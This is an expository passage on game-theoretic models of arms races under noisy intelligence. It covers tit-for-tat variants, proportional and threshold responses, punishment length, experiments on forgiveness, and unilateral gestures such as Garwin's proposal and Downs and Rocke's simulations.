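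How much cheating a government can forgive also depends on the payoffs. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and describe a generous rule that punishes only two thirds of defections. With those numbers, a rival gains 2 by cheating once and loses 3 in a round of retaliation, so a patient rival is deterred only if punishment follows at least two thirds of the time. They also describe rules called equalizers, which give every opponent the same average payoff whatever it does. With the 4, 3, 2, 1 payoffs and no errors, forgiving exactly half of all cheating is an equalizer. A patient rival then averages 3 a year whether it restrains itself or arms, so it has no reason to prefer either. A government would have to forgive well under half, since it can only guess at its rival's payoffs and patience.

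### Tournaments with noise

Molander (1985) and Bendor (1987) showed mathematically that uncertainty harms strict reciprocity, but they did not establish which rule would do best against a variety of other rules. To find out, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament with noise in *When in Doubt*. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the rules that did well were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

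Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reused the 63 rules from Axelrod's second tournament and added four designed for noise. These were generous tit-for-tat; contrite tit-for-tat, which does not retaliate against a defection that its own defection provoked; Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the previous round; and a more generous version of Pavlov. In 1 per cent of moves, a player made the opposite move from the one its rule called for.

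Generous tit-for-tat scored best at that noise level, but contrite tit-for-tat overtook it as noise rose. Wu and Axelrod also ran an "ecological" version, in which successful rules became more common over time. Generous tit-for-tat did well early on, but contrite tit-for-tat eventually dominated. Wu and Axelrod concluded that generosity works better when the other players have not adapted to noise, and contrition when they have. Neither version of Pavlov did well.

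Tournament results depend on who enters. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament had anyone submitted it, but it came 24th in the second. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used machine learning to train new rules against more than 170 opponents. In their noisy tournaments, the trained rules and one designed by a person ranked highest. A government can't train its policy on thousands of practice rivalries, and it faces one rival instead of 170. The ranking of rules is therefore weaker evidence than the repeated failure of strict tit-for-tat under noise.

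People show a similar pattern. Crescenzi and colleagues report that in a 1971 experiment by Wilson, which had no noise, pairs of male students cooperated more with an opponent playing strict tit-for-tat than with one that limited its runs of retaliation. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise reduced cooperation when a partner reciprocated strictly, and they argued for generosity as the remedy.

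### Why contrition needs the rival's estimate

Contrition's success in Wu and Axelrod's tournament depends on the kind of error they studied. Their players sometimes made the wrong move, but both sides saw the move correctly. In an arms race, this kind of error occurs when a government fails to control its own buildup. Suppose A's government decides to hold back, but a shipyard finishes two submarines that the government had meant to cancel. Both A and B can see that A has broken the bargain.

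Contrite tit-for-tat deals with this by tracking each player's standing. As Boerlijst and colleagues define it, a player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round, or if it defected while it was in good standing and the other player was not. A player retaliates only when it is in good standing and its rival isn't. A loses its good standing by building the two submarines. The next year, B builds in reply and keeps its good standing, while A holds back. A does not answer B's buildup because it knows the buildup was deserved. The year after that, both hold back and the retaliation ends.

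Now suppose that A held back, but B mistakenly thinks A has armed. B believes A has lost its good standing, so B arms. A doesn't know about B's mistake, so it treats B's buildup as cheating and retaliates. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that contrite players then fall into the same mutual reprisals as tit-for-tat players.

A could have stopped this by accepting B's buildup as if A had provoked it, but only if A knew that B's estimate was wrong and in which year. Signorino found that contrite tit-for-tat was generally among the best performers, but this applies to arms races only to the extent that governments know when they appear to have provoked a rival. When A doesn't know, it can only fall back on generosity, excusing some buildups that seem unprovoked because B may be replying to something A never did.

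A state playing Pavlov doesn't need this information, because its response doesn't depend on who started a quarrel. If B misreads A and arms, the two have made different choices, so both arm the next year. That year's choices match, so both then return to restraint. In another illustrative calculation, two Pavlov players who each misread the previous round 5 per cent of the time show restraint 86 per cent of the time. Boerlijst and colleagues also found a more cautious variant, Prudent Pavlov, that withstands errors of both kinds. But ordinary Pavlov offers restraint to an aggressive state every second year. It also ends a quarrel only after a year in which both sides arm, and in a real arms race the weapons from that year remain.

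### Answering part of a buildup

All these rules treat arming as a yes-or-no choice, but a government usually sees a number of rival weapons and can choose how many to build in reply. In a proportional response, it builds a fixed fraction of the increase it observes. Suppose A and B have tacitly settled on 100 missiles each, and each year each side sets its excess above 100 to a fraction k of the excess it saw on the other side the year before.

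If both overestimate by a constant bias β, the excess stops changing when it equals k times the sum of itself and β. The solution is

steady excess = kβ / (1 − k).

At k = 0.5 the steady excess equals β. At k = 0.8 it is four times β, and as k approaches 1 it grows without limit. With exact matching (k = 1) there is no steady level. Each side adds β every year, because each matches an excess that is partly its own analysts' error, and the other side then matches the resulting buildup. The formula helps explain why Downs and Rocke were wary of setting the bias in their simulation any higher.

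Noise does not push the average up in the same way, but it does make forces wander. If each year's errors are independent, with a variance of σ², the long-run variance V of a state's excess must equal k²(V + σ²), so

V = k²σ² / (1 − k²).

The table below applies both formulas to the earlier missile figures, a bias of 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 15. These calculations are also illustrative.

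| Fraction answered (k) | Steady excess caused by bias | Standard deviation caused by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 31 |
| 1 (exact matching) | 100 after ten years, and rising | 47 after ten years, and rising |

The formula for noise assumes that governments cut their forces after underestimating a rival as readily as they add to them after overestimating it. Few governments would scrap missiles because one year's estimate was low. If both sides build after high estimates and do nothing after low ones, the errors no longer cancel. If neither side starts with an excess, noise with a standard deviation of 15 missiles then has the same average effect in the first year as a bias of about 6 missiles.

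A small k limits the damage from errors, but it also weakens the penalty for cheating. Suppose, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, that each extra missile benefits its owner by 1 a year and harms the other side by 2. An extra missile then gains 1 this year and brings a reply that does 2k of harm next year, so restraint is the better choice only if k is greater than 1/(2δ). If δ is 0.86, k must exceed 0.58, and a bias of 10 adds about 14 missiles to each side. If δ is only 0.6, k must exceed 0.83, and the same bias adds about 50. Crescenzi and colleagues report that Joshua Goldstein (1995) reached a similar result in a formal analysis. He found that returning only part of a rival's move is nearly as effective as returning all of it in most situations like the prisoner's dilemma, because great powers care a good deal about the future. The less a state cares about the future, the larger the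 fraction needed to deter it.

A proportional reply can preserve deterrence under noise better than a forgiving yes-or-no rule such as generous tit-for-tat. A state following generous tit-for-tat that misreads its rival will sometimes punish restraint and overlook arming, which gives the rival less reason to hold back. With a proportional reply, if errors in the state's numerical estimates average zero, each extra missile the rival builds still brings k extra missiles in reply on average, however noisy the estimates are.

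The share of a rival's buildup that a state answers, k, determines how far an aggressive rival can pull ahead. If the rival adds 30 missiles whatever the response, a state that answers half of them ends up 15 behind, and one that answers four fifths ends up 6 behind. Whether that is dangerous depends on m, the ratio of arms that an attacker needs in Fearon's model. Setting aside delays and errors, a state that starts level and answers at least 1/m of its rival's buildup never lets the rival reach that ratio. If both sides answer exactly 1/m and overestimate each other's buildup by β, the steady excess on each side is β/(m − 1). When m is 3, each can answer a third of what it sees, and a bias of 10 missiles adds 5 to each side. When m is 1.1, each has to answer about 91 per cent, and the same bias adds 100.

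## Threshold replies: how much apparent cheating to ignore

A state that matches a fixed share of every buildup it detects will also respond to buildups that never happened, because its estimates contain errors. It could instead ignore any estimate below a threshold and retaliate in full against anything higher. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more real buildups, so the best level depends on how each kind of error affects the rival's behaviour.

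### The trigger model

The theory comes from the study of cartels. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) considered firms that each hold back output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell, and the price can fall either because a member sells too much or because demand is weak. The firms therefore settle on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, they keep holding back. When the price drops below it, they all sell as much as they would without collusion, then hold back again after a fixed number of periods.

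If the trigger and the length of the price war are right, no firm cheats, because the added risk of a price war outweighs the profit from cheating. Price wars still happen, since demand is sometimes weak. Any firm can work out that weak demand caused the low price, but it has to fight the price war anyway. If firms ignored low prices whenever they believed no one had cheated, a firm that did cheat would also go unpunished, and all of them would start cheating.

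Downs and Rocke applied the model to arms control in a later book, *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). A state's estimate of its rival's forces replaces the price, and an estimate above the threshold triggers a period of unrestrained building. This policy requires a government to build in response to an alarm it has every reason to think is false. A government would find that hard to do, especially as both sides would be better off skipping the punishment. In practice, a government is also unsure what its rival wants, so it learns something about the rival's aims from an alarm and has another reason to respond.

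Firms all see the same price, so they know when a price war has begun and why. States usually keep their estimates of each other's weapons secret, so a rival may not know that an estimate has crossed the threshold for a reply. But an estimate of B's missiles identifies B as the suspected cheater, whereas a low price doesn't show which firm cheated.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth c to a state and a year of mutual buildup is worth 0. An alarm ends restraint permanently. Let α be the chance of an alarm in a year when the rival held back, and β the chance in a year when it built up. For a rival that always holds back, the bargain is worth this year's c plus the discounted value of the bargain if it survives:

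V = c + δ(1 − α)V, so V = c / (1 − δ(1 − α)).

If the rival cheats for a year, it gains an extra amount G, but the chance that it loses the bargain rises from α to β. Its expected loss is δ(β − α)V, so it holds back if

G ≤ δ(β − α)c / (1 − δ(1 − α)).

Lowering the threshold raises β, which strengthens deterrence. It also raises α, which weakens deterrence in two ways. Punishment depends less on what the rival does, and the rival has less to lose by cheating because the bargain will probably collapse soon anyway.

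For illustration, let δ be 0.9, c be 1, and the noise be normally distributed. The buildup is twice the standard error (the standard deviation of the noise), or 30 missiles if the standard error is 15. The last column compares the value of the bargain with its value if there were no false alarms.

| Threshold (standard errors) | False alarms (α) | Detection (β) | Largest gain deterred | Value of restraint kept |
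|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 84% | 2.5 | 41% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 69% | 3.5 | 62% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50% | 3.6 | 83% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 2.6 | 95% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 16% | 1.4 | 99% |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 reduces a state's deterrence by about a quarter but increases the share of value it keeps from 62 to 95 per cent. Below about 1.8, lowering the threshold further weakens deterrence. A government that responds to suspected cheating by tolerating less of it may therefore give its rival more reason to cheat.

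The best threshold is the highest one that still deters the rival. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, cheating gains 1 a year and mutual restraint is worth 1 more than a mutual buildup, so a threshold of 3 still deters the rival. The state would miss five out of six buildups at that threshold, but the rival holds back because even a small added risk of losing a bargain worth almost 10 outweighs a gain of 1.

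These figures assume that only one side raises alarms. If each state watches the other, and an alarm on either side ends restraint, the share of value kept falls to 46 per cent at a threshold of 1.5 and to 90 per cent at 2.5. Both thresholds then deter cheating that would bring gains of up to about 2.4, so the lower one no longer has any advantage.

Unknowingly overstating the rival's forces in effect lowers the threshold. If analysts overstate them by 10 missiles, a state with a threshold of 1.5 keeps only 35 per cent of the value and deters gains of up to 2.2 instead of 3.5. With a threshold of 2.5, it keeps 77 per cent. If the standard error doubles, so that the same buildup equals only one standard error, even the best threshold deters gains of no more than about 1.4.

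### How long to punish

Green and Porter's firms end their price wars after a while, and states could do the same. If both sides build for n years after an alarm and then return to restraint, the value of the bargain rises to

V = c / (1 − δ + αδ(1 − δⁿ)),

but the largest gain deterred is now δ(β − α)(1 − δⁿ)V. With a threshold of 1.5, a ten-year punishment deters gains of up to 2.6 and keeps 72 per cent of the value, and a five-year punishment deters gains of up to 1.8 and keeps 80 per cent. A one-year punishment could never deter a gain of 1, even with perfect detection. It costs a cheater less than a year of retaliation under tit-for-tat, because the cheater builds too, instead of holding back while its rival builds.

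The ten-year punishment deters about as much as permanent punishment with a threshold of 2.5, which keeps 95 per cent of the value. In this example, then, rare and severe punishments are better than frequent and mild ones. If the punishment is just long enough to deter a gain of G, the bargain is worth on average

c − G/(L − 1)

a year, where L is β/α, the number of times likelier an alarm is when the rival has cheated. L is about 10 at a threshold of 1.5 and about 50 at 2.5. To deter a gain of 1, the state loses about 11 per cent of the value of restraint to false alarms at the lower threshold and 2 per cent at the higher one.

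This result assumes that the noise is normally distributed, so that a very high estimate is much stronger evidence of cheating than a fairly high one. Intelligence errors often don't follow that pattern. During the missile gap, for example, the size of American estimates of Soviet missile numbers was no evidence that they were right. The cartel model also leaves out the weapons that remain after a punishment. Both are reasons to prefer shorter punishments than the formula suggests.

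### Waiting for more evidence

A state can improve L by averaging several years' estimates. The average of n independent estimates has a standard error √n times smaller than that of a single estimate, so a buildup equal to two standard errors of a one-year estimate equals four standard errors of a four-year average. In the next table, the threshold is 2.5 standard errors of the average, punishment is permanent, and a rival that cheats does so throughout the review period.

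| Years between reviews | Detection at each review | Largest yearly gain deterred | Value of restraint kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 2.6 | 95% |
| 2 | 63% | 2.6 | 97% |
| 3 | 83% | 2.2 | 98% |
| 4 | 93% | 1.7 | 99% |

Reviewing every two years deters cheating as much as reviewing every year, with fewer mistaken punishments. With longer gaps between reviews, detection keeps improving but deterrence falls, because a cheater gains for several years before being punished and gives less weight to a punishment that is further away.

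Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found another advantage in waiting. They showed that when partners are patient and monitoring is imperfect, reporting information sooner makes cooperation harder. Suppose the partners review several periods at once and punish only if the evidence looked bad in every one. That one threat deters cheating in each period, so the partners bear the expected loss from false alarms once per review instead of once per period. The punishment must be severe because it will seldom happen. The partners must also not see the evidence before the review, because a partner that knew the first period had gone well could safely cheat in the rest. Arms rivals meet this condition more easily than business partners do, since neither rival normally sees the other's estimates.

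Arms also suit pooling because a missile built this year will probably still be there next year, when analysts can count it again. But pooling helps little if the analysts repeat the same mistake. It is also dangerous if the response window (the time from the start of a rival's breakout until a reply would come too late) is short. A government that needs three years to respond to a five-year breakout can't spend four years collecting evidence. It could use two thresholds, responding at once to a very high estimate but waiting for a second if the first is only moderately high.

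### How large a buildup a state can afford to miss

An undetected buildup does no lasting harm in the calculations above, but in Fearon's model of arming it can let the rival reach m, the ratio of arms needed for a successful attack. When m is 1.5, both states build three units and stop. If one of them skips a turn on the way there, the other attacks. War or coercion is also very likely if the states start with two units against one. With three against two, the weaker state will probably catch up in time, and peace follows, because a one-unit lead matters less when both sides have more arms.

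A hidden buildup is decisive once it reaches (m − 1) times the force level the two sides started from. If m is 1.5, 50 hidden missiles are enough against a rival with 100, but a rival with 400 could still defend itself. This limits how tolerant a state can be when forces are small. If the standard error is 15 missiles, a state with a threshold of 1.5 standard errors has a 5 per cent chance of missing a buildup of 47 missiles, and a state with a threshold of 2.5 has the same chance of missing one of 62. To keep the chance of missing a decisive buildup at 5 per cent or less, the two sides must each start with at least 94 missiles at the lower threshold, or about 124 at the higher. Two states that want to make deep cuts therefore have to improve their intelligence or accept more false alarms.

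The state also has to allow for its rival's estimate of m. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, warn that governments have often overestimated the chances of a successful attack. Their examples include Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, which both turned into long wars. A rival that makes this mistake will attack with a smaller lead than it needs.

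#### What repetition can and cannot do

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, note that by standard game theory, repeated dealings should produce more cooperation than the usual one-shot model of security competition predicts. Fearon argues that this reasoning fails when arms are very low. Tit-for-tat and similar rules work only if the victim of cheating survives to retaliate. If the cheater can conquer it first, no threat of later punishment can hold arms below the lowest level at which a one-period breakout is no longer worthwhile. In his basic model, no threat is needed to keep states from arming beyond that level, because an extra unit would cost money and gain nothing.

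In a later model, from Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms also influence how the two states settle other disputes, so a state may want more than it needs for deterrence. The states can limit this competition through repeated play, but what Fearon calls the war constraint keeps arms from falling below a minimum that depends on the danger of attack. Paying for deterrence also makes peace less attractive, which in turn makes deterrence harder.

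Bressler and colleagues extend this later model and find that states at peace become steadily worse off as attack gets easier, because they have to spend more on deterrence. If attack becomes easy enough, war is the only equilibrium. More controversially, they find that states can then be better off than they were in a heavily armed peace, because the wars are short and decisive. They urge caution about this finding, and past failures to win wars quickly are a good reason for it.

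Fearon's earlier paper also considers a security seeker facing a greedy state. In all five of his numerical examples, the chance that the security seeker arms first and the greedy state then gives up is above 97 per cent, because the greedy state has no use for an army that cannot win. The security seeker ends up with more arms than its rival, so a government that judged aims by the size of an arsenal would mistake the security seeker for the greedy state.

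### How people respond to noisy cheating

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

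Players cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when the benefit was 3 points and in 49 to 61 per cent when it was higher. In the treatments with higher benefits, they cooperated again after a partner's first defection 63 to 67 per cent of the time. Once they had begun to punish, they returned to cooperation in only 18 to 33 per cent of cases. Many said afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an error.

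| Choices reversed (benefit of 8 points) | Overall cooperation | First defection ignored | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were more tolerant when errors were possible, but they were less tolerant when errors were frequent than when they were rare. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

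The most common cooperative strategies in the noisy games with higher benefits used simple thresholds, retaliating only after two or three bad rounds in a row. With a benefit of 8 points and one choice in eight reversed, tit-for-two-tats would have averaged 29.7 points per game against the estimated mix of strategies, compared with 21.0 for constant defection. Even so, 23 per cent of players in that treatment appeared to defect all the time. Many of them hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it would earn them more points.

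Players in these games saw what their partner had done and were unsure only whether the partner had intended it. Fudenberg and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette that is closer to Green and Porter's model. Players in that experiment saw only a noisy number, which did not reveal who had defected, and they mostly based their triggers on the latest number alone.

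#### The Payback strategy

In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data from the 2012 experiment with one more strategy, Payback, which is close to contrite tit-for-tat. If one player defects alone, the other defects in the next round while the offender cooperates to make up for the loss. Both then return to cooperation.

In a calculation with a benefit of 8 points, two players following the same strategy could expect to earn 48 points if no errors occurred, whether they used Payback, tit-for-tat or permanent punishment. With one choice in eight reversed, they could expect 38.8 points under Payback, 30.6 under tit-for-tat and 19.6 under permanent punishment. Payback loses least because its punishment is short and lowers only the offender's score, while the victim's rises. Under permanent punishment both players lose, so the victim would have reason to call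 it off.

Bigoni and colleagues also found that Payback is an equilibrium in every treatment, including the one with a benefit of 3 points, where the original paper had concluded that constant defection was the only equilibrium. They estimated that 7 to 15 per cent of players in the noisy treatments used Payback. When they included Payback among the possible strategies, tit-for-tat's estimated share fell to zero in four of the six treatments. The shares depend on which strategies the researchers include, but tolerant strategies remained common in the new estimates whenever errors were possible and the benefit was above 3 points.

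Like contrite tit-for-tat, Payback would be harder for states to follow, because a state may not know that it has set off an alarm. In the experiment, both players saw each defection.

### Cheating below the threshold

A rival that knows the threshold may keep its cheating below it. In Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, a player could have exploited tit-for-two-tats by defecting every other round. Against the mix of strategies players actually used, the best plan in the treatments with higher benefits was to defect once at the start and then play a tolerant strategy. This would have earned between 0.2 and about 5 per cent more than the best cooperative strategy, but the researchers found no sign that anyone did it. That is only mildly reassuring, because the players had about 90 minutes to learn, while a government has years to study its rival's habits.

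Noise discourages small cheating because any extra missile makes an alarm a little more likely, but the effect may be too weak. Suppose a buildup gains its owner 1.25 a year for each standard error of extra missiles. A threshold of 2.5 just deters a buildup of two standard errors, which gains 2.5. But a buildup of one standard error gains 1.25 and adds only about 0.5 in expected punishment, so the rival will choose the smaller buildup. A threshold of 2 deters even the smallest cheating if the gain is no more than 0.4 per standard error, and a threshold of 1.5 raises this limit to about 0.7. With permanent punishment and the same discount factor, no threshold can raise the limit above about 0.9.

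Green and Porter's firms deal with this temptation by settling on outputs high enough that the profit from selling a little more would not make up for the added risk of a price war. The equivalent in an arms race would be a tacit ceiling higher than either state would choose if each could see the other's weapons perfectly. If another missile is worth less to a state the more missiles it has, there may be a ceiling high enough that neither state wants to exceed it even slightly.

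A government could also keep its threshold secret or vary it, but this is less effective than lowering it. Suppose the threshold averages 2.5 standard errors and varies with a standard deviation of one. The state then raises a false alarm in about 3.9 per cent of years, as often as it would with a fixed threshold of about 1.8. The fixed threshold punishes small cheating more reliably, because the first few extra missiles raise the chance of an alarm about 40 per cent more than they would under the varying one. A rival that doesn't know the threshold may also guess too high and set off a punishment it would otherwise have avoided.

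The best protection is probably to compare the rival's total force, not only this year's additions, with the level the two sides originally settled on. Suppose a rival adds half a standard error of missiles every year and the threshold is 2.5 standard errors. If the state accepts the larger force as normal each year, the chance of an alarm stays at about 2 per cent a year. If it keeps the original level as its baseline, the chance of an alarm is 73 per cent within five years and 92 per cent within six. These figures assume that errors are independent from year to year. If the same roof hides the same missiles from the analysts every year, the rival can build up slowly for much longer before it triggers an alarm.

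## Opening gestures towards a rival of unknown aims

Matching rules and thresholds protect restraint that already exists. Two states in the middle of an arms race have none to protect, and if each copies the other, the race goes on. One of them has to build less than it could and watch how the rival responds. This gesture may end the race if the rival was already willing to stop, but the state gives up weapons for nothing if the rival prefers racing to mutual restraint.

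People do sometimes escape from this position. Crescenzi and colleagues describe a 1965 study in which Rapoport and Chammah had 70 pairs of players each play 300 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half the players defected at first, and cooperation then became even less common, but it began to recover after a number of rounds. A government risks more than a poor score by cooperating first, so it might reasonably be slower to try.

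### The break-even belief

Suppose that an unanswered gesture costs a state L, and that an answered one brings it a net benefit B, both compared with making no gesture. If p is the probability that the rival would reciprocate, the gesture is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. It pays when

p > L / (L + B).

With L = 2 and B = 6, the break-even belief is 25 per cent. A state can therefore gain on average from making the gesture even if it thinks its rival is probably aggressive.

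If willing rivals fail to notice 40 per cent of gestures, only 60 per cent of them respond, and the break-even belief that a rival is willing rises from 25 per cent to 42 per cent (0.25/0.6). Silence also becomes harder to interpret, because a willing rival may have missed the gesture. By Bayes' rule, a state that starts out 70 per cent confident that its rival is willing should be 48 per cent confident after one unanswered gesture and 27 per cent after two. It should therefore try twice and then stop, because its confidence is then below the break-even level, although 16 per cent of willing rivals would have missed both gestures.

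### Garwin's offer

Richard Garwin's proposal to temporarily halve American nuclear forces kept L small. Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, made the proposal at a forum that *Harper's* published as *Is There A Way Out?* (1985). The moderator, Thomas Powers, said that the United States and the Soviet Union each had roughly 10,000 nuclear weapons ready to fire. Garwin thought 1,000 warheads would eventually be enough to deter an attack: 400 on small single-warhead missiles in silos, 400 on submarines and 200 on cruise missiles carried by aircraft. The United States could therefore have set aside half its force and still had about five times as many warheads as Garwin thought it would need.

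The six-week deadline also limited the loss. Downs and colleagues argue that if a state can see and answer its rival's move within a week, the race should be modelled as a new game every week. Garwin's offer would have made each round six weeks long, rather than the year or more a budget takes. The offer also gave Moscow a reason to respond, since the American cut would become permanent only if the Soviets made one too.

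But a willing government might need more than six weeks to agree on a cut and carry it out. If only three willing rivals in ten could answer in time, the break-even belief in the example above would be 83 per cent. Doubling the deadline might double L to 4, but if six in ten could then answer in time, the break-even belief would fall to 67 per cent. A government choosing a deadline has to consider how quickly its rival can act as well as how long it can safely wait.

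A gesture that gives up so little is also weak evidence of peaceful aims, as Kydd's model of reassurance implies. Soviet planners could have objected that the remaining American warheads were more than enough to destroy their country, and that mothballed bombers could return to service. A rival may therefore learn more from what a state gives up than from how much. Garwin argued that the United States could slow the race by ceasing to threaten the Soviet Union's own strategic forces. An aggressive state needs weapons that can destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, while a state that wants only to deter an attack can do without them.

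Downs and colleagues quote a much older version of this argument. When the great powers made Belgium neutral in the 1830s, the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, wrote that the Belgian fortresses were no longer points of attack on France. He thought France should see this as proof of the other powers' "pacific spirit". The concession was part of a negotiated settlement, but it would have reassured France for the same reason that giving up first-strike weapons might have reassured Moscow.

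A state also has to choose a gesture its rival can see. At the *Harper's* forum, the journalist Gregory Fossedal objected that the weapons best able to survive an attack, such as mobile missiles, are the hardest to verify, and that easily verified weapons are vulnerable. A rival might not notice a cut in the survivable weapons, and a state that kept only the vulnerable ones might tempt its rival to strike first. Garwin's plan partly avoided this problem by keeping the new single-warhead missiles in fixed silos.

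Robert Johansen of the World Policy Institute suggested a different gesture, in which the United States would not test any major weapon until the Soviet Union had tested its own version. Congress had already applied this principle to anti-satellite weapons. Its appeal is clear from the history of MIRVs, missiles that each carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Powers recalled that the United States began deploying them in 1970, after briefly considering a ban, and that the Soviet Union followed in 1975. Americans then began to worry about the safety of their land-based missiles. Waiting would have meant giving up at most a five-year lead, though nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have waited too.

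### A simulated race

*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* tested gestures in a computer simulation of two states already in an arms race. A state's payoff each turn depends on both sides' arms levels and on how much it has just built. The cost of an increase is quadratic, so each extra weapon built in a turn costs more than the last. Downs and Rocke chose this form because factories and political systems cannot handle unlimited increases. A separate formula applies when a state cuts its arms.

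The payoffs use four constants. Three are fixed, with b and c at 1 and d at 0.5. The fourth, a, is 6 in the base case and 3 in a case where arms bring less benefit. The simulation varies three parameters in all, one at a time from the base case. Downs and Rocke did not present every combination because they thought readers would struggle with eight charts at once. Readers can therefore learn little from this design about what happens when two conditions are unfavourable together.

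With these payoffs, a state's best increase in the current turn is the same whatever its rival does, so its only reason to build less is to influence the rival. This fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the assurance game, in which a state no longer wants to build once its rival has stopped. A security seeker would probably gain more from a successful gesture than the simulated state does.

Both sides start at this individually optimal rate, which they have kept up for some time. The race cannot get much worse, because the rival is already building as fast as it wants to. Downs and Rocke wrote that starting from a lower rate would have strengthened their conclusions but made them more complicated to present. Even so, the starting point largely leaves out the real danger that a rival might mistake restraint for exhaustion and build faster than before.

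#### Three kinds of rival

The simulated rival follows one of three rules. Under reciprocity, it adds as much as the other state added in the previous turn. Under deadlock, it repeats its own last increase whatever the other state does.

Under the third rule, cautious reciprocity, the rival compares the state's last increase with its own increase one turn earlier. If the state's was at least as large, the rival matches it, up to the rate that is best for itself. If the state's was smaller, the rival recognises a gesture and makes a smaller concession in return, adding an amount midway between the two increases.

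The table applies these rules to an invented race in which each side has been adding 10 missiles a year. The state adds only 4 a year for two years, then matches the rival's additions from the year before. Each cell gives the state's additions first and the rival's second.

| Year | Reciprocity | Deadlock | Cautious reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 10 | 4, 7 |
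| 3 | 4, 4 | 10, 10 | 7, 5.5 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 10, 10 | 5.5, 7 |
| 5 | 4, 4 | 10, 10 | 7, 5.5 |

The second year of restraint is essential because a gesture has to last until the rival has had time to see it and respond. If the state went back to copying the rival after one year, it would add 10 in the second year, the same year the reciprocal rival cut its additions to 4. The two would then take turns adding 4 and 10, like the tit-for-tat players who never recover from a mistake.

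The cautious rival reciprocates only part of what the state offers, even when the gesture lasts two years. A government that expected an equal reply might wrongly conclude that the gesture had failed. Partial replies may be common among real states. Crescenzi and colleagues report that Goldstein, who studied relations between great powers, found "weak reciprocal responses and strong inertia in foreign policy".

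### Choosing the size of a gesture

Downs and Rocke measured a gesture by the proportional change in the state's payoff. If the payoff is P₀ with no gesture and P_G with a gesture of size G, the measure is

(P_G − P₀) / P₀.

They estimated the gesture's effect on the payoff separately against a rival in deadlock and a reciprocal one. If a gesture lowered the payoff by 5 per cent against a rival in deadlock and raised it by 15 per cent against a reciprocal one, for example, it would again break even at a 25 per cent probability that the rival was reciprocal.

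A state loses very little by making a small gesture when it is already building at the rate that suits it best, because the last few weapons are barely worth their price. Suppose, in the invented race, that a state loses one tenth of the square of its cut in each year that it holds back, and gains 1 for every missile its rival does not build. Doubling the cut then quadruples the yearly loss but only doubles the gain from an equal reply. The next table shows the totals over ten years if the state again holds back for two years before it copies its rival.

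The last two columns allow for mistakes. A willing rival responds only if it estimates that the state has added 7 missiles or fewer in a year, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 missiles. For simplicity, the rival has one chance to notice the gesture and responds either in full or not at all.

| Cut in yearly additions | Loss against deadlock | Gain against reciprocity | Break-even belief | Chance of being noticed | Break-even belief with noise |
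|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 14 | 5% | 37% | 15% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 20 | 14% | 63% | 22% |
| 6 | 7.2 | 18 | 29% | 84% | 34% |
| 8 | 12.8 | 8 | 62% | 95% | 65% |

A deeply suspicious state can still risk a small gesture, but noise makes small gestures less attractive. Suppose the state thinks its rival is equally likely to be reciprocal or in deadlock. If the rival sees everything, a cut of 2 is worth 6.6 on average and a cut of 6 is worth 5.4. With noise, the cut of 2 is worth only 1.9 and the cut of 6 is worth 3.4. A cut of 4 is the best in the table with or without noise. A state with a poorly informed rival should therefore make its gesture somewhat larger, or easier to see, than it otherwise would.

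#### The triangle of beliefs

When a rival may be following any of three rules, a state's beliefs about it consist of three probabilities that add up to 1. Downs and Rocke drew each set of beliefs as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty that the rival follows one of the rules, and the other points represent different degrees of doubt.

They compared seven strategies for the state, some of which let it punish the rival by building faster than the individually optimal rate. They simulated each strategy against each rival, then weighted the payoffs by the probabilities at each point in the triangle to find the strategy with the highest expected payoff there. This divides the triangle into areas, each with its own best strategy. A government that cannot assign exact probabilities to its rival's aims can still see whether its choice depends on them.

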